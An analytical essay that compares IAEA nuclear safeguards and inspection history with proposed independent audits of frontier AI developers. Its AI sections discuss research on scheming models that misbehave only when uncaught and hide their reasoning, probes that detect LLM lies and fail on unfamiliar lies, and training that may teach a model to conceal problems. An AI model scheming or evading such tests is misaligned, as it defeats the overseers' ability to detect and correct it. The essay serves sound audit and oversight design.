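The Board of Governors approved the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* in May 1997. Comprehensive agreements mainly concern nuclear material, so a state could make centrifuge parts or study enrichment without any uranium present and report none of it. Article 2 of the protocol closes most of that gap. A state must describe:

- fuel-cycle research that it funds, authorises or controls, even if the work uses no nuclear material
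- every building on each nuclear site, its use, and its contents if they aren't obvious
- the manufacture of certain equipment, such as centrifuge rotor tubes and electromagnetic separators
- uranium mines, large stocks of raw uranium and some kinds of waste
- exports of listed nuclear equipment, and imports if the IAEA asks
- its plans for the fuel cycle over the next ten years

The state must also make "every reasonable effort" to report private research on enrichment and reprocessing. The first declaration is due within 180 days, and the state updates most of it every year.

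A dishonest state can leave things out of this declaration too, but it takes a bigger risk. Before 1991, Iraq had no duty to tell the IAEA that a factory was making magnets for separators. Under the protocol, failing to declare this would have been a violation, and a single purchase order or photograph could have exposed it.

Articles 4 and 5 give inspectors "complementary access" to check these declarations. Where they may go depends on why they want to.

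| Place | Permitted purpose | If the state can't let inspectors in |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere on a declared nuclear site; declared mines, raw uranium stocks and waste | To check, selectively, that nothing undeclared is there | No alternative to access |
| A decommissioned facility | To confirm that it is out of use | No alternative to access |
| Declared research, manufacturing and import locations elsewhere | To resolve a question or inconsistency in the declaration | The state must try to satisfy the IAEA by other means |
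| Any other place the IAEA names | To take environmental samples that may resolve a question or inconsistency | The state must try to offer samples from nearby, or other means |

Inspectors must normally give at least 24 hours' written notice, stating their reasons and what they plan to do. If they are already inspecting a site and want to see another building there, they need to give only two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. If they find an inconsistency, they must let the state explain it first, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit.

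Article 6 sets out what inspectors may do on arrival. On a nuclear site, they can look around, take samples, measure radiation and attach seals. At a factory that makes listed equipment, they can also examine production and shipping records. At a place the agency chooses, they may only take environmental samples at first, but they can look around and measure radiation if the samples don't resolve the question.

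These rights would have made a large difference at Tuwaitha. Inspectors visiting the declared reactors could have asked to see any other building on the site and entered it two hours later. Tarmiya would have been harder to inspect because Iraq had not declared it. The agency would have needed a reason to pick Tarmiya, and a specific question about Iraq's declaration, before it could ask to take samples there. Iraq might have offered samples from outside the fence instead, but those could have been enough, since a working enrichment plant usually sheds particles.

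The protocol does not give inspectors the right to go anywhere at any time. They had that right in Iraq only because the Security Council imposed it after a war. Article 4 bars the agency from checking declarations "mechanistically or systematically", and the Board must separately approve sampling across a wide area to search for unreported plants. The protocol binds only states that agree to it.

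The Additional Protocol also does not give inspectors a general right to question people or read procurement files. Iran was applying the protocol voluntarily in September 2005, when the IAEA reported that important questions remained open after two and a half years of intensive inspections. The agency asked Iran to go beyond its safeguards agreement and the protocol by providing access to individuals, procurement documents and dual-use equipment, which has both civil and military uses.

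### Managed access

A state may worry that inspectors will see commercial designs, or details that could help another country build a bomb. Article 7 lets it ask for managed access, which limits what inspectors learn to what they need for their work. Staff might cover a machine, clear papers from a desk, switch off screens or take the inspectors along an agreed route. But inspectors must still be able to give credible assurance that the place contains nothing undeclared. If covering a machine would prevent that, the state has to protect its secret another way.

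The host can prepare a good deal within the notice period. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations, the Commerce Department passes the IAEA's notice to the company. If the company asks and a team is available, the government can send one before the inspectors arrive to help staff identify export-controlled technology and national security information.

### Which models and checkpoints

An AI auditor could begin, as the protocol does, by requiring the company to report more. The list might include every checkpoint that staff or automated tools use, research models the company never plans to release, versions with safeguards removed, copies of weights held by partners, and large training runs planned for the coming year. As in the nuclear case, a company could still lie, but omitting any of these items would now be a breach, whereas before nobody could have objected.

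Developers have already given auditors some access to unreleased models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models at the time, including the models' reasoning traces. An auditor should also ask the company to preserve models, because the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack could not query the research model responsible. A company could keep such a model in an isolated environment and let an auditor test it there.

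Apollo Research would go further and examine how a model came to behave as it does. Its paper *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) is about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. According to the paper, a scheming model must meet two conditions to escape detection. It must be good at misbehaving only when its developers can't catch it, and its reasoning must be too obscure for testers to work out what it would do in other circumstances.

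If a model acquires both properties during training, the finished version may pass every test, even though an earlier checkpoint would have misbehaved clumsily or reasoned openly about its plans. Apollo is very uncertain about this but considers it likely. If scheming is impossible to detect from the moment it appears, testing earlier checkpoints won't help.

Apollo suggests deepening access in stages. The easiest stage is testing intermediate checkpoints. The evaluator can either send the developer a fixed set of tests to run, or query the checkpoints directly. Direct queries are more useful because the evaluator can follow up on a strange answer.

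A deeper assessment would include the training data, the tasks the model practised on, the rules for rewarding it and records of what it did. A checkpoint test can show that a model games an artificial exercise, but not whether training repeatedly rewarded it for doing so. This material also helps show whether the problem came from one faulty dataset, which is fairly easy to fix, or from incentives spread over hundreds of training tasks.

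Apollo also wants developers to record each problem they see during training and what they change in response. For example, staff who notice alarming reasoning might add training examples with nicer-looking reasoning. Doing this once may be sensible, but after enough rounds they may have taught the model to stop showing the problem without fixing its cause. A review of the final data might miss this because each addition looks harmless on its own. Apollo admits that nobody yet knows how much of this is too much.

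These assessments could run alongside training, so they need not delay a release. The case for them rests on a prediction that scheming models will emerge, since Apollo writes that nobody has yet seen one emerge in the wild. Apollo also intends to carry out such assessments itself. Early checkpoints seem worth testing even if the prediction is wrong, because companies use unfinished models internally and those models can cause harm without scheming.

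### How deep to look

A neural network processes its input in layers, and the numbers each layer produces are called activations. Auditors often assume they would learn more from activations than from the model's answers alone. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much more auditors would learn and tested whether extra data or computing power could make up for missing access.

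Small neural networks, called probes, served as simulated auditors. The experiments varied how deep a probe's access to the audited model went, how many queries or transcripts it received, and how large it was. Each combination ran 64 times on each of three tasks.

In the first task, the probe had to estimate the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. The audited models were 1,650 small classifiers, simple programs that sort cases into two categories. Greater access reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. Increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller probes, and using a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. The small benefit from greater access makes sense because the answer depends entirely on the model's outputs.

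The second task simulated a dishonest developer. The probe sent a query to one of 1,500 small classifiers, and the developer sometimes returned the model's response to a different input, chosen to look plausible. The researchers scored probes by how often they rated a manipulated response as more suspicious than an honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Probes given only the model's final prediction scored about 0.5, regardless of how much data or computing power they had. Adding the raw score behind the prediction raised this by 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer by 0.06 and the first hidden layer by 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. With full access the average was therefore about 0.69, which is clearly better but still far from reliable detection.

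The third task was to detect lies by four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The transcripts came from an existing dataset in which the model was instructed either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. The probe was given the question and the reply, but not the instruction.

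 The probe saw the question and the reply, but not the instruction.

Access to the hidden layer closest to the output raised the probes' score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. More transcripts could make up for some of the missing access, but not all of it. Probes scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one layer.

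The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one new kind of lie, in which a model under pressure picks a different answer from the one it normally gives, two of the models brought the score down to about 0.5. More transcripts often made these results slightly worse, probably because the probes were learning details of the familiar lies. An auditor who reports a lie detector's success rate should therefore say which kinds of lies it was trained on.

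These are still simulations. The first two tasks used toy models with five inputs each, and none of the three gave the probe training data, company logs or staff to talk to. But Goyal and colleagues also cite an earlier exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. These results suggest that an auditor should decide what it wants to find out before it negotiates how deep its access will be. More test runs may be more useful than a model's activations for measuring how often it gives bad advice, but outputs alone may be useless for detecting whether the company is passing off one response as another.

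### How much notice

Iraq needed days and a convoy of lorries to move its magnets, but a developer can delete a checkpoint or change a setting in minutes, so the protocol's 24 hours' notice would give an AI auditor little protection. The auditor needs permanent access or the right to inspect without notice for anything a company could alter quickly, such as which model is running on which chips. Advance notice does less harm for old training records if the company has already given an outsider a digital fingerprint of them.

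The two-hour rule might transfer better. An auditor examining one training run who finds a reference to another could have the right to see the second run's records the same day. Without such a rule, the company can treat each follow-up as a new request and spend weeks negotiating it.

### How to protect secrets

Apollo Research distinguishes two kinds of secret. Some information, such as training data, is valuable mainly in bulk. An evaluator can study it on the developer's own machines, with a limit on how much data can leave them. Other secrets, such as an improvement to a training algorithm, fit in a sentence or two. An evaluator can remember these regardless of any computer restrictions, so the developer has to rely on confidentiality agreements.

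To limit how many of these secrets an evaluator learns, Apollo suggests starting with an old training run, or with only the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently. An evaluator could also send instructions for a model to score the training data, and receive only the scores. The evaluator would probably still need some raw data to check whether the instructions worked.

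Brundage and colleagues propose borrowing the "clean room" from company mergers, where a small team studies confidential files in isolation and takes no part in decisions in which the information could be exploited. They also suggest letting different auditors see different parts of a company, and giving them monitored computers. More technical protections are at an early stage. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that keeps the model secret from the auditor and the tests secret from the developer, but only on small systems not in real use.

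Developers are also considering cruder ways to protect their secrets. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI feared embedded assessors could carry secrets to competitors. The measures under discussion included having company staff watch the assessors work and barring assessors from being embedded at one developer while working at another.

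States have a similar right to send someone along with IAEA inspectors, provided the escort doesn't delay or impede them. In AI, an escort creates an additional problem, because anyone who watches an auditor design a test can prepare the next model for it. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want test environments that the company can't observe. As a reasonable compromise, company staff could check what leaves the test environment without watching what happens inside.

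The protocol's "other means" clause is probably the most useful thing to copy. A developer that refuses an auditor all access to something should have to propose another way to answer the auditor's question. For example, a developer unwilling to show its training code might let the auditor's program search the code for a particular reward rule and return the matching lines.

### Four levels of assurance

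Brundage and colleagues combine many of these choices into four AI Assurance Levels. At higher levels, auditors can see more and have to take less on trust. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, date from January 2026.

| Level | Length and cost | Main access | Still taken on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Queries to several versions of one system, with some safeguards off; a few internal documents | Most of what the company tells the auditor |
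| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, samples of training logs, computing records, past incidents, staff interviews | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and training data; authority to examine any system, process or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
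| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, several independent teams, unannounced inspections | That nobody has invented an evasion technique the designers did not foresee, and that well-studied cryptography is sound |

Brundage and colleagues recommended the first level for every frontier developer, and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They say a second-level audit can catch carelessness and selective reporting of good results, but not an undisclosed training run. A company could therefore pass while hiding a training run, much as Iraq passed inspections in the 1980s while hiding nuclear work.

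The third level goes further than the Additional Protocol, since IAEA inspectors can't examine a government's decisions. Brundage and colleagues describe the fourth as "treaty-grade", but it too would require much more than nuclear treaties do, including destructive tests on samples of hardware and rewards for staff who report hidden computing. AI auditors may need the extra access because they have no equivalent of the uranium particles that remain after a cover-up. But because both levels go beyond nuclear inspection, auditors can't cite it as proof that companies would accept such terms.

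### What Anthropic and OpenAI have granted

In September 2026 the chief executives of both companies promised outside evaluators access like that of employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive it. Anthropic said it aimed to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six people had received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic could still require some redactions. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

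A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four assessors. OpenAI gives each assessor access based on the subject it will assess.

| Assessor at OpenAI | Subject | Main access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, records of changes to training, monitoring systems, researchers |
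| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run to date using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts | Checkpoints, training and test transcripts, and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts, safety documents |
| Goodfire | How models work internally, to help monitor and correct training | Model internals, studied with Goodfire's own software |

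Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Among other questions, the team examines whether models are rewarded during training for undermining control. Apollo had proposed a similar assessment of training runs in July.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower arrangement, a six-week visit starting in early December, and states that the access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves each visiting staff member and decides whether they may see anything beyond the agreed material. If it refuses, Transluce can appeal to executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will also publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined.

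States can also reject individual inspectors, so staff approval isn't unusual in itself. But if a state's repeated rejections impede inspections, the Director General can refer the matter to the IAEA's Board, which the state doesn't control. Transluce's final appeal is to a committee connected with the company it is assessing.

Critics said the programme fell short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described it as much more restrictive than "employee level" access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the assessors chosen and the questions they would study, but agreed that the terms did not meet the pledge. Mowshowitz also thought Goodfire's role looked like contract work, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

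METR's agreement with OpenAI is scoped to a chosen training run, but within that run METR sets its own priorities and can design new searches and experiments as it learns more. The weakness is that METR can't follow a lead into another run without permission. It has a better chance of following a lead across runs at Anthropic, although Anthropic's other evaluators receive less access than METR does.

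### Does an auditor need to be like an employee?

Goyal and colleagues' experiments support only part of the case for giving auditors employee-like access. Most of the benefit in their lie-detection task came from one layer of activations, which a company could provide through a secure connection without having auditors work on site. For the fairness task, the company could have offered more queries instead.

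The main advantage of working inside a company is probably learning what to ask for, which their experiments did not test. An auditor who reads internal discussions and talks to staff may happen to learn of a checkpoint that an outsider wouldn't know to request. Staff can also help an auditor understand a confusing record, much as former plant workers helped the IAEA in South Africa.

METR has already used its deeper access to Anthropic to publish one assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides remained significantly uncertain. So even very good access does not settle every question. Because Anthropic withheld most of the evidence METR found most informative,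 readers have to rely on METR's judgement, which makes its independence more important.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it is too close to the company, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it were held to the standards that accountants must meet.

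Gyges wrote a month before the access began, so the criticism concerns the arrangement, not the work done under it. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack shows that METR can publish findings that embarrass a developer. Still, working beside a company's staff every day could make the problem worse without anyone acting dishonestly. An assessor may come to share the staff's view of which risks are normal, and an audit should question that view.

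The usual remedies deal mainly with money. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company, limit how much an audit firm earns from one client, and require a gap before people move between the auditor and the company. These rules make sense, but they wouldn't prevent friendships between embedded auditors and the developer's staff. Rotating the embedded auditors would help more, though they would leave just as they became familiar with the developer's work. A developer could also give a second, unconnected group ordinary access and plenty of test runs, then compare its findings with those of the embedded team.

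Restricting an assessor to one developer at a time to protect trade secrets would make it harder for the assessor to compare companies and notice when one tolerates something the others would treat as an emergency. It would also keep the assessor from spreading specialist knowledge over several clients, which is one of Apollo's reasons for using outside assessors. A firm could instead keep separate teams for separate developers and let them share only general methods, though this is easier for a large firm than for one with a few dozen specialists.

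Gyges's objection about revocable access is harder to answer with staffing rules. A state that wants to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty must give three months' notice, and its safeguards obligations continue in the meantime. An audit agreement could include the same term. The company could still end the agreement, but it couldn't cut off the auditors' access on the day they asked about a particular model.

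## Using information the inspected party did not supply

The Additional Protocol lets IAEA inspectors take samples at places a state has not declared, but they have to know which places to ask for, and a state that is hiding something won't tell them. Since the early 1990s, the agency has gathered information from satellites, trade records, the press and other governments, and compared it with the state's reports and its own inspection results. It calls this work state-level evaluation, because analysts judge a state's nuclear activities as a whole instead of one facility at a time. The method has helped the agency test suspicions about secret programmes, but most of those suspicions have come from foreign intelligence services.

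### Three streams of information

The IAEA described the method at length in its *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), which it wrote to answer critics. Most of the information comes from states. At the time, they sent about 700,000 accounting entries and 2,100 Additional Protocol declarations a year. Inspectors add measurements, camera footage, seals and swipe samples.

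The third stream is everything else, including scientific papers, patents, company websites, trade data and pictures from about 20 commercial satellite firms. Other governments may report suspicious orders that their exporters turned down, or pass on what their intelligence services have learned. The agency says these tips are a very small part of its information, but sometimes an important one.

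Analysts look for inconsistencies between a state's declarations and other information. If two states run a joint research project, both should declare it. Some radiotherapy machines contain depleted uranium as shielding, so a state's reported stock should be consistent with a separate IAEA directory of radiotherapy centres. Particles on a swipe sample should match the processes the state says it runs in that building. When something doesn't fit, staff first check for a mislabelled sample, a laboratory error or contamination. Then they ask the state to explain, and may follow up with an inspection.

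For every state with a safeguards agreement, a group of staff led by a country officer does this work throughout the year. The group also plans the inspections and prepares the evaluation behind the agency's annual conclusion. A director, a departmental committee and a quality-control section review that evaluation. The agency had no unit for studying open sources in the 1980s. It set one up in 1991, the year it learned of Iraq's programme.

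### Choosing what to inspect

Analysts also work out how each state could obtain material for a bomb, given the plants and skills it has. This is called acquisition path analysis. The IAEA gives the example of a state that has declared a uranium conversion plant and a research reactor. One path would have four steps:

1. Take declared uranium from the conversion plant.
2. Make it into targets for irradiation in a secret workshop.
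3. Irradiate the targets in the declared reactor, which turns some of the uranium into plutonium.
4. Separate the plutonium in a secret reprocessing plant.

Inspectors then aimed to detect each step. Iraq's five-gram plutonium experiment at Tuwaitha followed a similar path. From the late 1980s, inspectors had worked through the Safeguards Criteria, which listed the tasks for each type of plant but not their purpose. The agency acknowledges that inspectors therefore concentrated on completing the list.

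A state has to get away with every step, so inspectors have several chances to catch it. If p1 to p4 are the chances of detecting each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of detecting at least one is

1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)(1 − p3)(1 − p4)

Suppose the four chances are 50, 10, 40 and 20 per cent. Inspectors would then detect something 78 per cent of the time. Now suppose the state could also secretly buy uranium abroad, with a 10 per cent chance of detection, and enrich it in a hidden plant, with a 20 per cent chance. Inspectors would detect that path only 28 per cent of the time.

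Better measurements at the conversion plant might raise the chance of detecting a diversion there from 50 to 90 per cent. The chance of detection along the whole reactor path would then rise to 96 per cent, but along the hidden-plant path it would stay at 28 per cent. A government that wanted a bomb would build the hidden plant, so the agency would do better to spend the money looking for secret purchases and construction. These figures are invented, and real ones would be very hard to estimate for secret plants, but they show why an inspectorate shouldn't keep improving the checks it already does best.

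Path analysis can also justify fewer inspections. Rockwood, the former IAEA lawyer, gives an example in the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*. If the agency is satisfied that a state has no secret reprocessing plant, it can inspect a power reactor that uses low enriched uranium once a year instead of four times. By 2014 the agency had tailored its inspections this way for 53 states, all of which had already received the broader conclusion. It wanted to extend the approach to every state.

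### The dispute of 2012 to 2014

The agency could now treat two states with the same agreement differently, and in 2012 Russia led a challenge to this approach. Rockwood was surprised, because Russia had supported the earlier reforms and, as a nuclear-weapon state, has no comprehensive agreement. According to *Iran and the Evolution of Safeguards* (Hibbs, 2015), Russia urged the agency not to encroach on states' sovereign rights, and other governments said they would not support the approach if it imposed additional or arbitrary obligations.

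The critics feared that inspectors would start making political and subjective judgements about governments. They complained that the agency's staff had gone ahead without approval from the Board of Governors or the General Conference. They also wanted a definition of "safeguards-relevant information", a category that includes tips from foreign intelligence services.

They had some reason to worry about intelligence. A government can't easily rebut an accusation if it can't see the evidence, and the states with the best intelligence services are not neutral. Intelligence can also be wrong. In early 2003 the United States alleged that Iraq had resumed its nuclear weapons programme. Inspectors looked for signs of this, found none, and turned out to be right.

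An 11-page report from the Director General in August 2013 did not settle the matter. The IAEA held six technical meetings with member states in the first seven months of 2014, then published a much longer supplementary document. The agency said there that it analyses what a state could technically do, not what it intends. It promised to tailor inspections on six grounds only: the state's type of agreement and latest safeguards conclusion, its nuclear capabilities, the competence of its accounting authority, the agency's ability to use particular inspection methods there, the state's cooperation, and the agency's past experience in the country. It would assess cooperation from facts such as whether reports arrive on time and whether inspectors get visas.

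The agency also promised to use the same procedures for all states with the same type of agreement. It said that staff check every intelligence tip before using it, always begin by asking the state concerned, and have found some tips not credible. It denied that it was claiming any new rights.

These answers limited the agency's discretion but did not remove it. Because the list of factors is closed, an analyst can't count a state's alliances against it. But the list doesn't fix how much weight each factor gets, so two groups of analysts could still treat similar states differently. Internal reviewers might notice, but outsiders can't check because the files are confidential. The alternative, inspecting every similar reactor equally often, would look fairer, but the agency would have to spend much of its budget where a secret programme is least likely.

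Some states argued that the agency could look for undeclared material only under an Additional Protocol. Others accepted that it could follow up signs of undeclared work but said it could not search for them. Writing for the Arms Control Association, Rockwood finds the first argument hard to understand and calls the second disingenuous. The comprehensive agreement covers all nuclear material, and the Board had told inspectors to check that South Africa's and North Korea's declarations were complete years before anyone drafted the protocol.

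Rockwood is probably right about the law, though the agreement can't be as plain as the article suggests, since the agency's lawyers had read it the other way in 1985. If the critics had won, a state could have avoided questions about secret plants just by not signing a protocol.

### Four later cases

The reforms began in the early 1990s, so the secret programmes discovered later are a fair test of them. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) points out that the agency does not report the absence of undeclared facilities in states with only a comprehensive agreement. None of the states below had a protocol in force during its secret work.

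| Case | Who found it first | Time from start to discovery | What the IAEA had been reporting | Additional Protocol in force at discovery? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, centrifuge enrichment | Foreign intelligence services, 2002 | About 17 years | No breach since safeguards began in 1974 | No |
| Libya, enrichment programme | American and British intelligence; Libya admitted it in December 2003 | About 20 years | Conclusions on declared material only | No |
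| Syria, reactor | Foreign intelligence services, by 2007 | Up to six years | Conclusions on declared material only | No |
| South Korea, plutonium separation | IAEA, from swipe samples, 1997 | 15 years | Conclusions on declared material only | No |
| South Korea, laser enrichment | South Korea, in its first protocol declaration, 2004 | Four years | Conclusions on declared material only | Yes, since February 2004 |
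| South Korea, chemical enrichment | IAEA, from open sources, 2004 | 25 years | Conclusions on declared material only | Yes, since February 2004 |

The agency had hints about Iran long before 2002. In 1991 Hibbs published an account of secret meetings between Iranian officials and A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist who supplied several countries with centrifuge technology. Governments also told the agency about possible undeclared work. Iran let inspectors visit a few of the suspected sites during the 1990s, but they confirmed nothing. A former head of safeguards later claimed that by early 2002 agency staff had suspected for about five years that Iran was breaking its agreement.

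In 2002 governments briefed the IAEA on a hidden enrichment site at Natanz, and the press reported it that August. Iran showed the site to the IAEA's Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, in February 2003, four months later than planned. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003) describes a nearly finished pilot plant for about 1,000 centrifuges and a second plant under construction that would hold more than 50,000. By November 2003 Iran had acknowledged 18 years of work on centrifuges and 12 on laser enrichment, according to an IAEA report quoted by the Acronym Institute.

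Once inspectors knew where to look, other outside information became much more useful. After repeated enquiries, a supplier country confirmed that it had sent Iran 1,800 kilograms of uranium compounds in 1991, which Iran had never reported. Open sources pointed to a workshop in Tehran belonging to the Kalaye Electric Company. Iran at first refused to let inspectors take samples there, because it had no protocol in force. When it relented, inspectors found traces of enriched uranium, even though Iran had altered the building in the meantime.

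Iran's secrecy about Natanz was not clearly a violation. Until February 2003, the rules Iran had accepted required it to send design information on a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The IAEA's list of Iran's failures that June covered the unreported uranium and the places where Iran had stored and processed it, but not the construction at Natanz. Analysts had missed a very large project partly because the rules let a state keep such a project secret until it was nearly complete.

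Libya gave up its programme voluntarily, though under pressure. It announced the decision in December 2003, after months of secret talks with the United States and Britain and two months after Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004), the Board commended Libya for the steps it was taking to correct its violations. Inspectors had not found the programme themselves, though they learned a lot about it afterwards.

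Israel bombed a Syrian reactor at Dair Alzour, in the east of the country, in September 2007, and Syria cleared the site within weeks. The IAEA heard about the reactor only in 2008. It complained that governments with information had not shared it in time and that Israel had used force before inspectors could establish the facts. Inspectors visited once, in June 2008. Syria then stopped cooperating on the issue, and analysts had to work out what the destroyed building had been.

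The inspectors' conclusions appear in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011). Commercial satellite images from 2001 to 2007 showed a building about the same size as North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. Pictures from two governments, taken just after the bombing, showed what looked like a reactor hall and a pond for used fuel. Syria said the site had a missile-related purpose and that the pumps by the river served a civilian water plant. But Syria connected the pumps to that plant only after the bombing. Before the bombing, a pipe ran from the building back to the river, as a reactor's cooling system would need.

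Syria also said it had bought large quantities of barite, a mineral often used in radiation shielding, for hospital treatment rooms, but the shipping papers listed the purpose as acid filtration. Inspectors found particles of processed uranium at the site. Syria said the particles came from Israeli missiles, which the agency thought unlikely given their shape and where they were found. The agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared.

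Each of these clues had another possible explanation, and the agency did well to reach a firm conclusion by combining them, but it did so nearly four years after the bombing. Some of the satellite images had been on sale since 2001 but were of little use until someone told the analysts which building to look at.

### How the protocol drew out South Korea's experiments

South Korea's undeclared work was tiny by comparison. In December 2002 and April 2003 the agency asked to visit a laser research centre in Daejeon, and South Korea refused both times. Its Additional Protocol took effect in February 2004. In March it let inspectors into the centre but wouldn't let them take samples until it had submitted its first declaration under the protocol. It still said that its laser enrichment research had used no nuclear material.

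The declaration arrived on 23 August and contradicted this. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004), South Korea disclosed that scientists had used lasers in 2000 to enrich uranium. They made about 200 milligrams, with an average enrichment of 10 per cent and a maximum of 77 per cent. The government said it had discovered the experiments only in June.

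That may be true, because officials preparing a declaration have to ask laboratories about their past research, which could have brought the experiments to their attention. Officials also had a reason to be frank because inspectors would be taking samples, and uranium particles in a laser laboratory would have been hard to explain. The protocol probably helped in both ways, and neither required inspectors to suspect the exact experiments.

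The other two South Korean discoveries came from different sources of information. In 1997, swipe samples from a research reactor in Seoul contained two particles with traces of plutonium. The agency treated the result cautiously because the technique was new, and when it raised the matter in 1999, South Korea did not admit to any plutonium work. More samples confirmed the finding in 2003. In March 2004, more than six years after the first result, South Korea acknowledged a 1982 plutonium separation experiment. An analyst's question about information in open sources then led South Korea to disclose a chemical enrichment experiment from 1979 to 1981.

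The IAEA did find some undeclared work by itself, but that work was on a very small scale. South Korea estimated that the experiment's fuel contained 0.7 grams of plutonium, less than a ten-thousandth of a significant quantity, and the agency's own estimate was of the same order of magnitude. Inspectors could take samples in Seoul because they already had access to the reactor there, but they had no such access at Natanz or Dair Alzour.

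### Has the strongest system ever failed?

Baker argues that the strongest form of nuclear safeguards, a comprehensive agreement with an Additional Protocol, has had "zero known major failures". Under comprehensive agreements without the protocol, inspectors repeatedly missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. Still, no state built a bomb while it belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and none tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under safeguards, though Iraq planned to.

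One objection is that the states that cheated had avoided the protocol. Baker concedes most of this, describing the protocol as nearly untested against secret weapons work. One study counts seven treaty members as having pursued nuclear weapons they were not allowed to have. Baker finds that only Iran did so with a protocol in operation, and Iran applied it for some years without formally bringing it into force. Inspectors took samples at three suspected sites in Iran and found processed uranium at all three. Baker counts this as a success, but adds that nobody yet knows how long after the undeclared activities the agency discovered them. Governments had also pointed the agency to at least some of the sites.

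One detected attempt is weak evidence of how often the system would detect others. If it caught only 5 per cent of secret programmes, it would have a 5 per cent chance of catching the only one attempted. Even detecting three out of three would be consistent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a true detection rate as low as 37 per cent.

If no government has tried to hide a plant while under the protocol, the protocol may be working. A government planning a secret plant may refuse to join because it expects inspectors to find the plant. In that case the protocol makes cheating harder, and inspectors can learn something from the refusal. But a government may also refuse because it dislikes intrusive inspections or wants something in return, so refusal alone is weak evidence of a secret programme.

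The other difficulty is that nobody can count programmes that are still secret. Baker suggests there are few, because states want nuclear weapons partly for deterrence and prestige and so have reason to reveal them. New leaders or changed incentives have also led governments to disclose old programmes, as in South Africa and Libya. These arguments apply better to finished bombs than to a research programme that a government quietly abandons. South Korea's experiments stayed secret for up to 25 years, and experiments at a few laboratories elsewhere could easily have stayed secret too.

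The agency is also still evaluating nearly half of the states that have both agreements. Nobody has found a secret weapons programme in a state that had received the broader conclusion. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the system would catch a determined government.

The IAEA would share the credit for a detection with others. Baker looked at the four states where the agency investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities, and found no case in which its ordinary methods had led it to such a facility first. In Iran, North Korea and Syria, it went to the sites mainly or entirely because of tips from intelligence services. In Iraq, it had exceptional powers from the Security Council.

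### What outsiders can see of an AI developer

An AI auditor can similarly sort information into what the developer reports, what the auditor's own tests show and what comes from other sources. Krawec recommends overlapping streams of information for AI because an auditor can check each against the others. Other sources are most useful for finding what a developer has left out, such as a training run it hasn't declared or an attack it hasn't noticed.

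The victim of an attack keeps its own logs, which the developer can't edit. But many victims won't know that an AI model was involved. The Philadelphia police didn't know that the false tip they received came from a Claude model until Anthropic told them. Public collections of AI incidents also miss cases that nobody has recognised as involving AI, and they rely heavily on press reports. An auditor can still use them to look for similar behaviour in several places, and ask why the developer's own account omits it.

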